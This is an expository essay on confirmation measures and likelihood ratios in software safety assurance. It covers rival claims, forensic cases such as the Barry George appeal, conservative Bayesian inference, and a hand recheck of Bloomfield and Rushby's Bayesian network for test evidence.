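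Z does not always rank evidence in the same order as the likelihood ratio. In the rare-fault example, a positive test with a likelihood ratio of 10 raised the probability of a fault from 1% to 9.2%, which covers little of the distance to certainty, so Z is 0.083. The clean rerun of an old test suite had a likelihood ratio of only 2, but it raised the probability of a claim from 0.95 to 0.974, nearly half the remaining distance, so Z is 0.49. Z makes sense as a record of progress towards certainty, but it is a poor test of whether evidence discriminates between a claim and its negation, because the rerun discriminates much less well than the positive test and still has the higher Z.

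Shogenji's measure, 1 − log P(C | E) / log P(C), also has a maximum of 1 for every claim. Its special property is that when two claims are independent of each other both before and after the evidence, their conjunction scores above any threshold that both claims exceed and below any threshold that both fall short of. Good's measure lacks this property. Suppose that evidence raises each of two independent claims from 0.5 to 0.9, a likelihood ratio of 9. Their conjunction rises from 0.25 to 0.81, a likelihood ratio of 12.8, so it would pass a threshold of 10 even though neither claim does.

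Shogenji's measure gives 0.848 for each claim and for their conjunction. The probabilities of independent claims multiply, so their logarithms add, and the conjunction's score always falls between the scores of its parts, or equals them if they are the same. Bloomfield and Rushby note that every measure with this property that also meets the other conditions they set ranks evidence in the same order as Shogenji's. Shogenji argues that only these measures, called justification measures, serve to increase true beliefs while reducing false ones, and that ordinary confirmation measures can rank beliefs inconsistently.

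Bloomfield and Rushby decline to adopt Shogenji's measure. They say that assurance usually calls for strong indications that evidence justifies a claim, and that the various measures are likely to agree about those. Another reason for caution is that the conjunction rule applies only to independent claims. Claims about one system are seldom independent, since a single mistake in the requirements can make several of them false. The measure also fails the test of negating the claim. When a claim's probability rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the measure gives 0.905 to the claim and −1 to the counterclaim.

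### Adding up evidence

Good's measure is additive, meaning that the weight of two items of evidence together is the weight of the first plus the weight of the second given the first. Taroni and colleagues count this among its main advantages and say that no rival measure has the property. However, the Eells and Keynes measures are also additive, because the total change in a probability is made up of the changes produced by each item in turn.

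Good's measure has an advantage when items of evidence are conditionally independent. Suppose two conditionally independent test reports each have a likelihood ratio of 9, and the claim starts at a probability of 0.5. The first report raises the probability to 0.9 and the second raises it to 0.988. Good's measure is 0.954 for both. The Eells measure is 0.40 for the first and 0.088 for the second, and the Keynes measure is 0.255 and 0.040. The two reports are equally good, so the second scores lower on the Eells and Keynes measures only because the assessor read it second.

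*Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity* (Vassend, 2015) gives a different argument for the same measure. It argues that if a confirmation measure has to be at least an interval scale, the only suitable candidate is Good's log-likelihood measure. The psychologist Stanley Stevens distinguished interval scales, such as degrees Celsius, where equal numerical differences represent equal differences in the quantity measured, from ordinal scales, such as finishing places in a race, where only the order is meaningful.

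Good's measure and the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure rank evidence in the same order, so most philosophers would count them as equivalent, but their scales differ. For likelihood ratios of 10, 100 and 1,000, Good's measure is 1, 2 and 3, while Kemeny-Oppenheim is 0.818, 0.980 and 0.998. Each tenfold increase in the likelihood ratio adds the same amount to Good's measure but a shrinking amount to Kemeny-Oppenheim.

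The choice between measures that rank evidence identically doesn't matter to someone who only wants a ranking. But an acceptance threshold depends on whether evidence substantially favours one hypothesis over another, and Vassend argues in *Confirmation and the ordinal equivalence thesis* that a ranking alone can't show this. A ranking also gives no reason to choose a particular threshold, although a threshold on one measure can be translated to another. For example, a likelihood ratio of 10 and a Kemeny-Oppenheim value of 0.818 accept exactly the same evidence. The logarithmic scale can provide a reason, because a team can work out how much each planned activity is likely to contribute towards a target. Raising a claim's probability from 0.5 to 0.95, for instance, requires a likelihood ratio of 19, or about 13 decibans.

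Vassend's other objection is that a likelihood ratio and its logarithm rank single results identically but can rank averages differently. Suppose that, if the software is correct, one analysis always yields a ratio of 10, while a second yields 80 half the time and 1 the other half. The second analysis has the higher average ratio (40.5 against 10), but the first has the higher average base-10 logarithm (1.00 against 0.95). A team that plans its testing by expected support therefore has to choose between the two measures.

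### The ace of hearts

Someone draws a card from a full deck and truthfully reports that it is an ace. This raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1/52 to 1/4. The ratio in the Keynes measure is 13, and the likelihood ratio is 17, because only three of the other 51 cards are aces. If the card is the ace of hearts, it must be red, yet the report leaves the probability that it is red unchanged at 1/2.

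Bloomfield and Rushby use this example because Assurance 2.0 arguments proceed deductively from accepted claims. With a threshold of 10, an assessor would accept "the card is the ace of hearts" and, in the next step of the argument, would then take "the card is red" as established, with no evidence for it. This happens because the accepted claim combines "ace" and "hearts", and the evidence proves the first but is irrelevant to the second.

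Their rule requires separate indefeasible support for each conjunct of an evidential claim. An assessor could also work out the probabilities of the claim's consequences and calculate the support for those. In the example, the support for "red" would be zero, making the gap obvious.

A better choice of measure helps a little, but doesn't remove the need for the rule. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004) discuss the related problem of irrelevant conjunction, in which somebody attaches an unrelated statement to a claim. Suppose the claim is that some software is correct, and the attached statement is that its user manual is accurate. Each has a prior of 0.5, and the two are independent. Correct software always passes the tests, and faulty software passes one time in five. After a pass, the three measures give these results:

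| Measure | "The software is correct" | "The software is correct and the manual is accurate" |
|---|---|---|
| Keynes (ratio) | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Eells | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Good (likelihood ratio) | 5.0 | 2.1 |

On the Keynes measure, the tests support the longer claim as much as they support the shorter one. On the other two measures they support it less, which is the kind of result Hawthorne and Fitelson want, and Fitelson also prefers the likelihood ratio for broader reasons. But the longer claim still gets positive support on every measure, and stronger evidence about the software would push that support past a modest threshold even if nobody had checked the manual.

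But the rule can't apply to every conjunction that logic allows. Any claim C is equivalent to the conjunction of "C or E" and "C or not E", where E is the evidence. Karl Popper and David Miller used this division in 1983 to argue against inductive probability. The evidence proves "C or E", but it always lowers the probability of "C or not E", unless it proves C or was already certain. For the static analysis of the new module, the probability of "the module is correct or the analysis was not clean" falls from 0.952 to 0.80. If every such conjunct needed support, no ordinary evidence would pass. A sensible reading limits the rule to the parts a claim actually states and the consequences that later steps of the argument draw from it.

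### How far the measures agree in assurance

To test Bloomfield and Rushby's expectation of agreement, the table applies five measures to examples already used.

| Evidence | Change in probability | Likelihood ratio | Keynes | Eells | Good | Z | Shogenji |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test report | 0.5 to 0.9 | 9 | 0.255 | 0.400 | 0.954 | 0.800 | 0.848 |
| Second test report | 0.9 to 0.99 | 11 | 0.041 | 0.090 | 1.041 | 0.900 | 0.905 |
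| Rerun of old test suite | 0.95 to 0.974 | 2 | 0.011 | 0.024 | 0.301 | 0.487 | 0.494 |
| Static analysis of new module | 0.20 to 0.80 | 16 | 0.602 | 0.600 | 1.204 | 0.750 | 0.861 |
| Positive test for rare fault | 0.01 to 0.092 | 10 | 0.963 | 0.082 | 1.000 | 0.083 | 0.481 |

The five measures put the five items in five different orders. The positive test for a rare fault ranks first on the Keynes measure and last on Z and Shogenji's measure. A project that required a likelihood ratio of at least 10 would accept the second test report and reject the first, while one that required a Keynes ratio of at least 1.5 would accept the first and reject the second. The measures can still differ widely when the evidence is strong. For a claim that starts at 0.95, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 gives a Z of 0.999 but a Keynes measure of 0.022, which most people would take for no evidence at all.

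Their expectation is right in one common situation, when an assessor compares two items of evidence for the same claim. The prior is then the same for both items, and every measure in the table rises with the posterior, so all the measures rank the items in the same order. A team deciding whether static analysis or more testing would support a particular claim more strongly can therefore use whichever measure it finds easiest.

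The measures begin to disagree when a project applies one threshold to claims with different priors, and a full assurance case has many such claims. Good's measure, or the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure with an equivalent threshold, is the safer choice there because a given score always corresponds to the same proportional change in the odds. The Keynes measure is useful for catching inconsistent judgements, but a low Keynes score is not a reason to reject evidence for a claim that was already probable.

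### Where the probabilities come from

All these arguments take the probabilities as given. Two assessors might agree that correct code gets a clean static analysis 96% of the time but disagree about how often faulty code does, one saying 6% and the other 30%. The first gets a likelihood ratio of 16 and the second gets 3.2. Both are coherent, meaning their numbers obey the laws of probability, and no symmetry condition or scale argument favours either.

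Lawyers have met the same difficulty with the prior probability of guilt, for which there are usually no frequency data. *In Defence of Subjectivity* (Bozza, Taroni and Aitken, 2026) answers that the objection rests on an outdated view of probability. Following Bruno de Finetti, it treats a probability as a coherent expression of what a decision-maker knows, which does not require data on past cases. This supports using a probability where data are scarce, but it does not help the two assessors decide whether faulty code gets a clean analysis 6% or 30% of the time. For that, someone has to find out how often the tool misses faults in this kind of code.

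## How the result depends on the rival claim

The two assessors who disagreed over whether faulty code gets a clean static analysis 6% or 30% of the time may agree about the tool but disagree about what kind of fault the program would have if it had one. Perhaps both know from trials that the tool gives a clean result to 2% of programs with memory errors and 42% of programs with logic errors. The first thinks that if this program is faulty, the chance that the fault is a memory error is 90%, which gives 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 42% = 6%. The second thinks the chance is 30%, which gives 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 42% = 30%. In that case, more trials of the tool wouldn't settle their disagreement.

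"The claim is false" usually covers many situations like these. To find the probability of the evidence under the counterclaim, an assessor has to divide the counterclaim into separate alternatives, R1, R2 and so on, and take an average:

P(E | ¬C) = P(E | R1) × P(R1 | ¬C) + P(E | R2) × P(R2 | ¬C) + …

The weight P(R1 | ¬C) is the probability the assessor gave the first alternative before seeing the evidence, assuming the claim is false. So the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the prior probability of the claim, but it does depend on the priors of the alternatives. Statisticians call a hypothesis composite if it needs such weights, and simple if it fixes the probability of the evidence by itself.

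### A thousand demands without a failure

Some safety systems, such as those that shut down a reactor, act only when something calls on them. Engineers describe their reliability by the probability of failure on each demand. Imagine that a team puts such a system through 1,000 independent, realistic demands and sees no failure. The claim is that the failure probability is 1 in 10,000. A system with failure probability p survives 1,000 demands with probability (1 − p)^1000, which is 0.905 if the claim is true. The likelihood ratio then depends on the rival:

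| Rival claim about the failure probability | Probability of 1,000 successes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.368 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.000043 | 21,000 |
| Either of these, with equal weight | 0.184 | 4.9 |

The test record is the same in all three rows, but if the project requires a ratio of at least 10, the record falls short in the first and third and passes easily in the second. An assessor who expects a bad system to be very bad, and gives the 1 in 1,000 alternative only a tenth of the weight, gets a ratio of about 25 and accepts the record.

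The third ratio is much closer to the first than to the second because a system that fails once in 100 demands almost never survives 1,000 of them. This alternative adds almost nothing to the average and only takes half the weight away from the other one. However unreliable it was, it could at most double the ratio of 2.5.

Rival claims with failure probabilities close to the claimed one are the hardest to rule out. Against a failure probability of 1 in 5,000, the ratio is only 1.1. If the counterclaim covers every failure probability above 1 in 10,000, an assessor who expects any shortfall to be small will learn little from the run. All these figures assume that the test oracle would have detected any failure.

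A second failure-free run of 1,000 demands has a ratio of only 2.5, because the first run all but eliminates the 1 in 100 alternative and leaves nearly all the weight within the counterclaim on 1 in 1,000. Together the two runs give about 12, whereas multiplying 4.9 by itself gives 24. The runs are independent for any particular failure probability, but they are not conditionally independent given the counterclaim, because it mixes two probabilities and the first run changes what an assessor should expect from the second.

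### Comparing the claim with one chosen rival

An assessor can avoid the weights by naming one simple rival. For example, the ratio of 2.5 against a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 contains no priors. Forensic scientists commonly work this way, comparing a prosecution proposition with a defence proposition. *Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* describes these pairs as mutually exclusive but not necessarily exhaustive, so they can't both be true but may both be false. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Communicating and Interpreting Statistical Evidence*, the great advantage of reporting evidence this way is that the expert doesn't rely on concealed priors.

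The drawback is that the ratio no longer shows whether the claim has become more probable. In *Confusion over the Likelihood Ratio* (2016), the statistician Norman Fenton imagines a man who claims he can make a fair coin land heads about 90% of the time. He then tosses ten heads in a row, which has a probability of about 0.35 if he has the skill and about 0.001 if he is lucky, so the ratio is about 350. But he may be using a double-headed coin, which would certainly give ten heads. If all three explanations start at 1/3, the probability of skill falls to 0.26 and the probability of cheating rises to 0.74. The same problem arises in software testing when a test oracle may accept every output. A long series of passes can strongly favour "the software is correct" over "the software is faulty and the oracle works", while making a useless oracle the most probable explanation.

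A party with an interest in the result can also choose a rival claim that favours it. Fenton's example is a raffle with 100 tickets, in which Joe holds numbers 3 and 99. A reliable witness says that the winning number was odd and in the nineties. The likelihood ratio for "Joe won" against "Joe didn't win" is 12.25. If the organisers instead choose the rival claim "the winning number was between 95 and 97", the ratio is 0.75, even though the witness's report raises the probability that Joe won from 1/50 to 1/5.

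He also describes a case, with the locations changed, in which an expert compared soil on a suspect's car with soil from the crime scene, which was near the suspect's home in Dorset, and with soil from a site 500 miles away in Perth. Naturally the Dorset soil matched better, but this didn't help to decide whether the car had been at the crime scene or somewhere else in Dorset. A team that quotes 21,000 for its failure-free run makes the same mistake if nobody seriously thought the system would fail once in 100 demands.

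*Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) goes further and argues that a likelihood ratio is personal. It argues that Bayesian decision theory applies to an individual's own decisions and doesn't justify an expert giving a juror a ratio to use in Bayes' rule. That seems too strong when the rival claim is simple, because anyone who accepts the model of the test gets the same ratio. The objection is fair when the rival is composite, but a test team can largely meet it by reporting the probability of the evidence under each alternative, as in the first two rows of the table, and letting the independent assessor weight the alternatives.

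### Residue in a coat pocket

Leaving out a possibility can also make useful evidence look worthless. *Problems with the Likelihood Ratio method for determining probative value of evidence* (Fenton, 2016) gives the example of Fred, whose DNA profile matches a sample from a crime scene. One person in 10,000 has this profile, and so does Fred's identical twin, Joe. The match is certain whichever twin left the sample, so the likelihood ratio for Fred against Joe is 1, and Fred's lawyers call the evidence neutral. But the sample might have come from somebody else. If Fred, Joe and "somebody else" each start at 1/3, the match nearly rules out "somebody else" and raises the probability that the DNA is Fred's from 33% to just under 50%. If Joe has a good alibi and starts at only 2%, while Fred and "somebody else" each start at 49%, the match raises Fred's probability to about 96%.

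Fenton and others have applied this reasoning to a murder case in which an appeal depended on a likelihood ratio of 1. The television presenter Jill Dando was shot dead in April 1999. About a year later, a forensic scientist found a single particle of firearm discharge residue in Barry George's coat pocket, and a jury convicted him in 2001. According to the Court of Appeal's *George v R* (2007), experts at the trial had suggested that the particle probably came from a gun George had fired.

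The scientist, Robin Keeley, later estimated that the chance of finding one or a few particles was 1 in 100 whether or not George was the killer. The jury had heard how unlikely it was that the particle came from somewhere else, but not that it was equally unlikely to be there if George had fired the gun. The court quashed the conviction, and at the retrial a jury that did not hear about the particle acquitted George.

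Fenton, Berger and colleagues (2014), in *When 'neutral' evidence still has probative value*, object that a ratio of 1 makes evidence neutral only if each hypothesis is the negation of the other. A report for the appeal compared the propositions that George "is the man who shot Ms Dando" and that he "had nothing to do with the incident". Neither would be true of an accomplice who never touched the gun. If such an accomplice was less likely to have a particle in his pocket than a man described by either proposition, finding one would make both propositions more probable.

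The size of this effect depends on the prior probability of the missing possibility. If that prior were 5% and the particle ruled the possibility out, the probabilities of the other two would rise only by a factor of 1/0.95, or about 1.05. In the twin example the missing possibility had a prior of 1/3 or more, which is why the supposedly neutral evidence mattered so much there.

A second difficulty in the judgment could matter more. One expert told the court that the particle was unlikely to have reached the pocket through contamination from elsewhere, and equally unlikely to have come from George firing a gun a year before. These statements are about the particle's source, and a killer's coat can pick up stray particles too. If each source had a 1 in 100 chance of leaving a particle, the killer's pocket would contain one about 2 times in 100 and an innocent man's 1 time in 100, a likelihood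 ratio of about 2. However, Keeley's own estimates compared George being the killer with George not being the killer. Those two propositions cover every possibility, so if his figures are right, the particle was neutral.

The dispute is therefore partly over which question the experts were answering when they said "equally unlikely". In *Barry George case* (2013), a summary of their paper, Fenton and colleagues say that the arguments recorded in the judgment, taken literally, still support the prosecution. They do not comment on the strength of the case as a whole, and they accept that the original trial may have overstated the value of the residue, which could have been enough to make the conviction unsafe. Biedermann, Hicks and colleagues replied to the paper in the same journal with *On the use of the likelihood ratio for forensic evaluation* (2014).

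### A black raven

The choice of rival can decide whether evidence counts for or against a claim. Finding a black raven can count against "all ravens are black", although it looks like support. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a one-page paper in which Good constructed an example. A bird-watcher knows that she is in one of two worlds. The first has 100 black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. She picks a bird at random from her world, and it is a black raven.

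The probability of observing a black raven is about 1 in 10,000 in the first world, where all ravens are black, and about 1 in 1,000 in the second. The likelihood ratio for "all ravens are black" is therefore about 0.1, and if the two worlds were equally probable beforehand, the claim's probability falls from 50% to about 9%. The black raven is mainly evidence that ravens are common, and in this example they are common only in the world that contains a white one.

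If the second world had 50 black ravens and 50 white ones, the ratio would be 2 and the same bird would support the claim. The way she picks the bird matters too. If she chose at random from ravens only, a black one would be certain in the first of Good's worlds and almost certain in the second, so the ratio would be 1.001.

If well-run plants usually log a few minor faults each month, and badly run ones often log nothing because nobody fills in the forms, an empty log should lower an assessor's confidence that a plant is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that assessors should consider other explanations of the evidence, and may have to collect more evidence to rule them out. For the empty log, an assessor might check whether the plant recorded a deliberately introduced fault.

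### Taking the worst prior

When the evidence is failure-free operation, assessors can't avoid the problem by listing a few rival claims, because the failure probability could be any number between 0 and 1. A full prior spreads belief over that whole range, and experts find it hard to divide belief among the bad values. Peter Bishop, Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood, Andrey Povyakalo and David Wright developed conservative Bayesian inference, a method for safety-critical software that doesn't require a full prior. Assessors state only the beliefs they are willing to defend, then calculate the least favourable result that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give.

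*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies the method to catastrophic robot failures. Operators will effectively collect only catastrophe-free data, which can only increase their confidence, so the paper argues that the inference has to be conservative. An assessor would typically state a belief such as "I am 90% confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001".

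In the example of 1,000 demands, suppose the assessors state only that they are 90% confident the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000, and they want to make the weaker claim that it is at most 1 in 1,000. The worst prior is the one under which a failure-free run supports this claim least. It puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000, because a system with a lower failure probability would be more likely to survive the run. It puts the remaining 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is false but the system's chance of surviving is still as high as possible.

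Under this worst prior, the claim of 1 in 10,000 has a rival of 1 in 1,000, so the likelihood ratio is 2.5, as in the first row of the table. Multiplying the prior odds of 9 to 1 by this ratio gives about 22 to 1, or 95.7% confidence. Every other prior that fits the assessors' statement gives at least this much confidence.

Using the worst prior means the assessors don't have to defend any opinion about how often a bad system would fail, but it gives a weaker conclusion or requires a longer test. If they had put the doubtful 10% at 1 in 100, the same run would have raised their confidence to more than 99.999%, or to about 97.8% if they had divided it equally between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. To reach 99%, they would need about 240 failure-free demands with all the doubt at 1 in 100, about 1,900 with the equal division, and about 2,660 with the worst prior.

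The worst prior depends on the question. Bloomfield and Rushby's airliner result, that a system will probably survive a further period ten times as long as its test, came from conservative Bayesian inference with 95% belief that the system has no critical faults. The other 5% covers systems that do have them. A system that failed very often would probably have failed during the test, and one that failed very rarely would probably survive the next period too, so the worst failure rate lies in between. After a 1,000-hour test, it is about one failure in 1,400 hours if the question is whether the system will survive another 1,000 hours, and about one in 4,100 hours if the question is whether it will survive another 10,000.

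The resulting probability of survival is at least 98.7% for the next 1,000 hours and at least 96.4% for the next 10,000. Most of this comes from the prior, since 95% confidence that the system has no critical faults guarantees at least a 95% chance of surviving any period, even without testing. Using the worst prior for 1,000 hours to calculate survival over 10,000 would give 97.5%, which is too high. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that no single prior is the worst for every question, and that any error from using the wrong one makes the result too optimistic.

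The team's observations and its model of the tests also affect the result. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests whose results may depend on each other, and finds that the worst prior differs according to whether any failures were consecutive.

Assessors can get a stronger result by specifying more of their prior beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the conservative answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the stated beliefs come closer to a full prior. If assessors specify too little, the evidence may not raise their guaranteed confidence at all. For example, if they say only that they are 90% confident the failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000, and want to support that same claim, the worst prior puts 90% of belief at 1 in 1,000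 and 10% just above it. A failure-free run is then practically as probable if the claim is false as if it is true, so their guaranteed confidence stays at 90% however long the system runs without failure.

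## Calculated models of test evidence

The figures for failure-free demands assumed a test oracle that detects every failure. Engineers usually derive the oracle from the same specification as the software, so a mistake in the specification can cause a failure that the oracle accepts as correct. Few assessors could allow for this in a single guess at how often faulty software passes its tests. A Bayesian network splits the guess into smaller ones. It is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which depend on which and a probability table for each. When someone observes one quantity, a program uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the others.

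### A network for one test result

Bloomfield and Rushby work through a network for test evidence in their December 2025 report. The specification, the system and the test oracle may each be correct or incorrect, and the tests may pass or fail. The system and the oracle depend on the specification, and the test result depends on the system and the oracle. The system is correct if it does what its users informally require, so it can be correct even when its specification is not.

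The specification is correct with probability 99%. If it is, the system is correct with probability 99% and the oracle with probability 95%. If it isn't, these fall to 50% and 2%. The last table gives the probability that the tests pass:

| | Correct oracle | Bad oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct system | 100% | 50% |
| Incorrect system | 5% | 30% |

Bloomfield and Rushby ran the network in Hugin Expert, a program that recalculates the other probabilities when the user fixes the value of one variable. In the network, the tests pass with probability 98.53% if the system is correct and 33.07% if it is incorrect. The system is correct with probability 99.49% if the tests pass and 59.21% if they fail.

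The first two figures give a likelihood ratio of 0.9853/0.3307, or about 3. The 99.49% is high mainly because the probability of a correct system was already 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 98.51% before any test, so it makes the tests look like stronger evidence than they are. Passing the tests cut the probability of an incorrect system from 1.49% to 0.51%. Bloomfield and Rushby also judge the weight of the testing to be poor. A project that required a likelihood ratio of 10 would count the claim as unsupported, though the assessor is more than 99% sure of it.

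A failure is much stronger evidence than a pass. Correct systems fail the test 1.47% of the time and incorrect ones 66.93%, so a failure divides the odds that the system is correct by about 46. The system is still more likely correct than not, because those odds were 66 to 1 before the test.

### Requiring a testable specification

Bloomfield and Rushby blame part of the weakness on the oracle, which strongly affects the result although nothing in the network checks it. An oracle is hard to assess directly, so they add an assessment of the specification's testability, meaning how likely tests derived from it are to reveal whether it is correct. DO-178C, the guidelines for software in civil aircraft, contains a similar objective, that developers can verify each low-level requirement. In the network, testability is high with probability 95% if the specification is correct and 20% if it is not.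 The probability of a correct oracle now depends on both:

| | High testability | Low testability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct specification | 99% | 70% |
| Incorrect specification | 2% | 1% |

If the team tests only when testability is high, a correct system passes with probability 99.45% and an incorrect one with probability 13.33%. The system is then correct with probability 99.85% after a pass and 36.33% after a failure. The likelihood ratio of a pass rises from 3 to about 7.5, while confidence after a pass rises by about a third of a percentage point. Rushby had published the same tables and outputs ten years earlier in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (2015). He also gave the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure, which rises from 0.49 to 0.76.

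High testability is also evidence that the system is correct, because incorrect systems more often have incorrect specifications, which usually have low testability. Before any test, finding high testability raises the probability of a correct system from 98.51% to 98.90%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.35. High testability and a passed test together have a likelihood ratio of about 10.

### Checking the figures by hand

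A hand calculation from the printed tables doesn't reproduce all of these outputs. If 10,000 projects followed the tables exactly, 9,900 would have a correct specification, and these would produce 9,801 correct systems and 99 incorrect ones. The other 100 projects would produce 50 of each, for a total of 9,851 correct systems and 149 incorrect ones.

The calculation then needs the probability that the oracle is correct. Using 95% and 2% gives correct systems a pass rate of 97.26%, while the published rate is 98.53%. The published rate results only if testability is already in the network with its value unknown. The oracle is then correct with probability 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 70% = 97.55% for a correct specification, and 0.20 × 2% + 0.80 × 1% = 1.2% for an incorrect one.

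Among the 149 incorrect systems, the 99 with a correct specification have about 96.6 correct oracles and 2.4 bad ones. The 50 with an incorrect specification have 0.6 correct oracles and 49.4 bad ones. In total, 97.2 incorrect systems face a correct oracle and 51.8 face a bad one. The number that pass is

97.2 × 5% + 51.8 × 30% = 4.9 + 15.5 = 20.4

which is 13.7% of 149, and not 33.07%.

Changing the probability that a bad oracle accepts an incorrect system from 30% to 85.7% reproduces the published figure. The passes are then 4.9 + 44.4 = 49.3, or 33.07% of 149. This change alone also makes every other published output agree to two decimal places, including the 13.33% for high testability. Since 85.7% is 30/35, someone may have entered weights of 30 for pass and 5 for fail, instead of the 30 and 70 that the printed table implies, and the program may have scaled them to add up to 100%. That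 explanation is a guess, but the agreement with the outputs leaves little doubt that the network used about 86%.

| | Printed entry (30%) | Entry that recovers the outputs (86%) |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect system passes | 13.7% | 33.07% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| Confidence after a pass | 99.79% | 99.49% |
| Confidence after a failure | 53.0% | 59.21% |
| Incorrect system passes, high testability | 7.6% | 13.33% |
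| Likelihood ratio of a pass, high testability | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Confidence after a pass, high testability | 99.91% | 99.85% |

The choice of entry changes the likelihood ratio by a factor of 2.4 but confidence after a pass by only 0.3 percentage points. Both confidence values look reasonable, so a reader who checked only the final confidence would have no reason to suspect an error. Tests of a testable specification would pass a threshold of 10 with the printed entry but not with the entry that reproduces the outputs.

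### How much each input matters

Bloomfield and Rushby call the probabilities in this example "plucked from the air" and say nobody should regard them as realistic. They value such a network for "what-if" exercises, which show how the parts of the evidence affect each other and which further evidence to look for. The table below is such an exercise. Each row changes one input to the version with the 86% entry.

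| Change | Confidence before the test | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.51% | 3.0 | 99.49% |
| Correct oracle accepts 1% of incorrect systems, not 5% | 98.51% | 3.2 | 99.53% |
| Bad oracle accepts 30% of incorrect systems, not 86% | 98.51% | 7.2 | 99.79% |
| Specification correct with probability 95%, not 99% | 96.55% | 1.5 | 97.73% |
| Specification correct with probability 99.9%, not 99% | 98.95% | 9.2 | 99.89% |

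Making the correct oracle five times stricter hardly changes anything, because few incorrect systems get past a correct oracle anyway. A team would therefore gain little by spending money there. The probability that the specification is correct matters far more, although the tests don't examine the specification. "The system is incorrect" is a composite counterclaim, which here covers systems with a correct specification and systems with an incorrect one. Incorrect systems with a correct specification pass about 7% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 14 against them. Those with an incorrect specification pass about 85% of the time, because their oracle is nearly always bad too, and the ratio is only 1.2. The overall ratio of 3 depends on the proportion of each kind, and therefore on how likely the specification is to be correct.

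An argument tree leaves out these connections. For the same example, Bloomfield and Rushby also draw an ordinary argument with subclaims about the specification, the oracle and the tests, to which they assign 99%, 92% and 97%. They average these to get 96% for the claim that the software is correct, and acknowledge that this treats the subclaims as independent. They recommend a network when subclaims depend on one another in complicated ways. The argument doesn't record these dependencies, so nobody can generate the network from it automatically, and someone who knows how the team derived the oracle has to draw that arrow.

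The exercises can also show that evidence bears on something other than the claim. Rushby found that, in a version of the network that included formal verification, changing the proportion of successful tests had a rather small effect on belief in the system and a larger one on belief in the oracle. In the testing network, a failure also affects belief in the oracle more. It lowers the probability of a correct system from 98.5% to 59.2% and that of a correct oracle from 96.6% to 37.8%. An engineer with these beliefs should check the oracle before looking for a fault in the software.

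### A second run of the tests

Suppose the team responds to the weak likelihood ratio by testing again. The earlier rule for a second item of evidence, E2, was that it raises the probability of the claim most if it would be surprising given the first item alone but expected if the claim is also true. In the network, a second pass would raise the probability of the claim by a factor of only about 1.001, because of the ceiling that a high prior sets. The likelihood ratio has no such ceiling. With the first item already accepted, the odds form of Bayes' rule is

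O(C | E1 ∧ E2) = [P(E2 | C ∧ E1) / P(E2 | ¬C ∧ E1)] × O(C | E1)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio of the second item given the first. Its denominator is the probability of observing the second item when the claim is false and the first item has already been observed.

The calculation for the network assumes that the same oracle judges both runs and that the runs are independent given the system and the oracle. About 49.3 of the 149 incorrect systems passed the first run. The oracle is bad for 90% of these, compared with 35% of all incorrect systems, because the first run removed nearly every incorrect system with a good oracle. Because their oracles are mostly bad, 38.3 of the 49.3 (78%) also pass the second run. Correct systems that passed once pass again with probability 99.3%, so the likelihood ratio of the second pass is 0.993/0.778, or about 1.3.

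Multiplying the first ratio by itself gives 8.9 for the two runs, but their true combined ratio is 3.8. The second run raises confidence from 99.49% to 99.60%. The assumption of independence also overstates the evidence from the second run, because a bad oracle that wrongly accepts an output due to an error in the specification will accept the same output every time.

If a second team writes a new oracle from the same specification, and the two oracles are independent apart from that specification and its testability, the second pass still has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. The ratio is low because 42.4 of the 49.3 incorrect systems that passed the first run had an incorrect specification, and a new oracle based on that specification will almost certainly be bad too, even if different people write it.

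The testability assessment examines the specification itself. Its likelihood ratio is 1.35 on its own, lower than that of a test run, but 3.4 after a pass. Among systems that passed, 95.5% of the correct ones have high testability, compared with only 28% of the incorrect ones, because most of those have an incorrect specification. A second test run, by contrast, is weaker evidence than the first.

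This recommendation depends on the disputed table entry. If a bad oracle accepts only 30% of incorrect systems, as in the printed table, the second run by the same oracle has a ratio of 4.1 and the testability assessment has a ratio of 2.5. Running the tests again would then expose many incorrect systems, because a bad oracle would reject them fairly often. A team would therefore rerun the tests under the printed value and assess the specification under the other. The final confidence after a single pass differs by only 0.3 percentage points between the two values, so comparing those results would not show how sensitive the choice is.

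### Testing combined with formal verification

The network in the 2025 report descends from a model that combines two kinds of evidence. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, asked how much confidence a safety claim gains when a second, different argument supports it. Engineers had borrowed the idea of using two arguments from system design, where two different components are safer than one because they are unlikely to fail together. A British defence standard had suggested combining a logical proof with statistical testing, but Littlewood and Wright pointed out that nobody had a theory of how much such a combination was worth.

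The claim is that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One argument, or leg, rests on tests that an oracle judged to be free of failures. The other rests on formal verification, a mathematical check that the system meets its specification. The assessor is uncertain whether the specification and the oracle are correct, and the two uncertainties may be connected.

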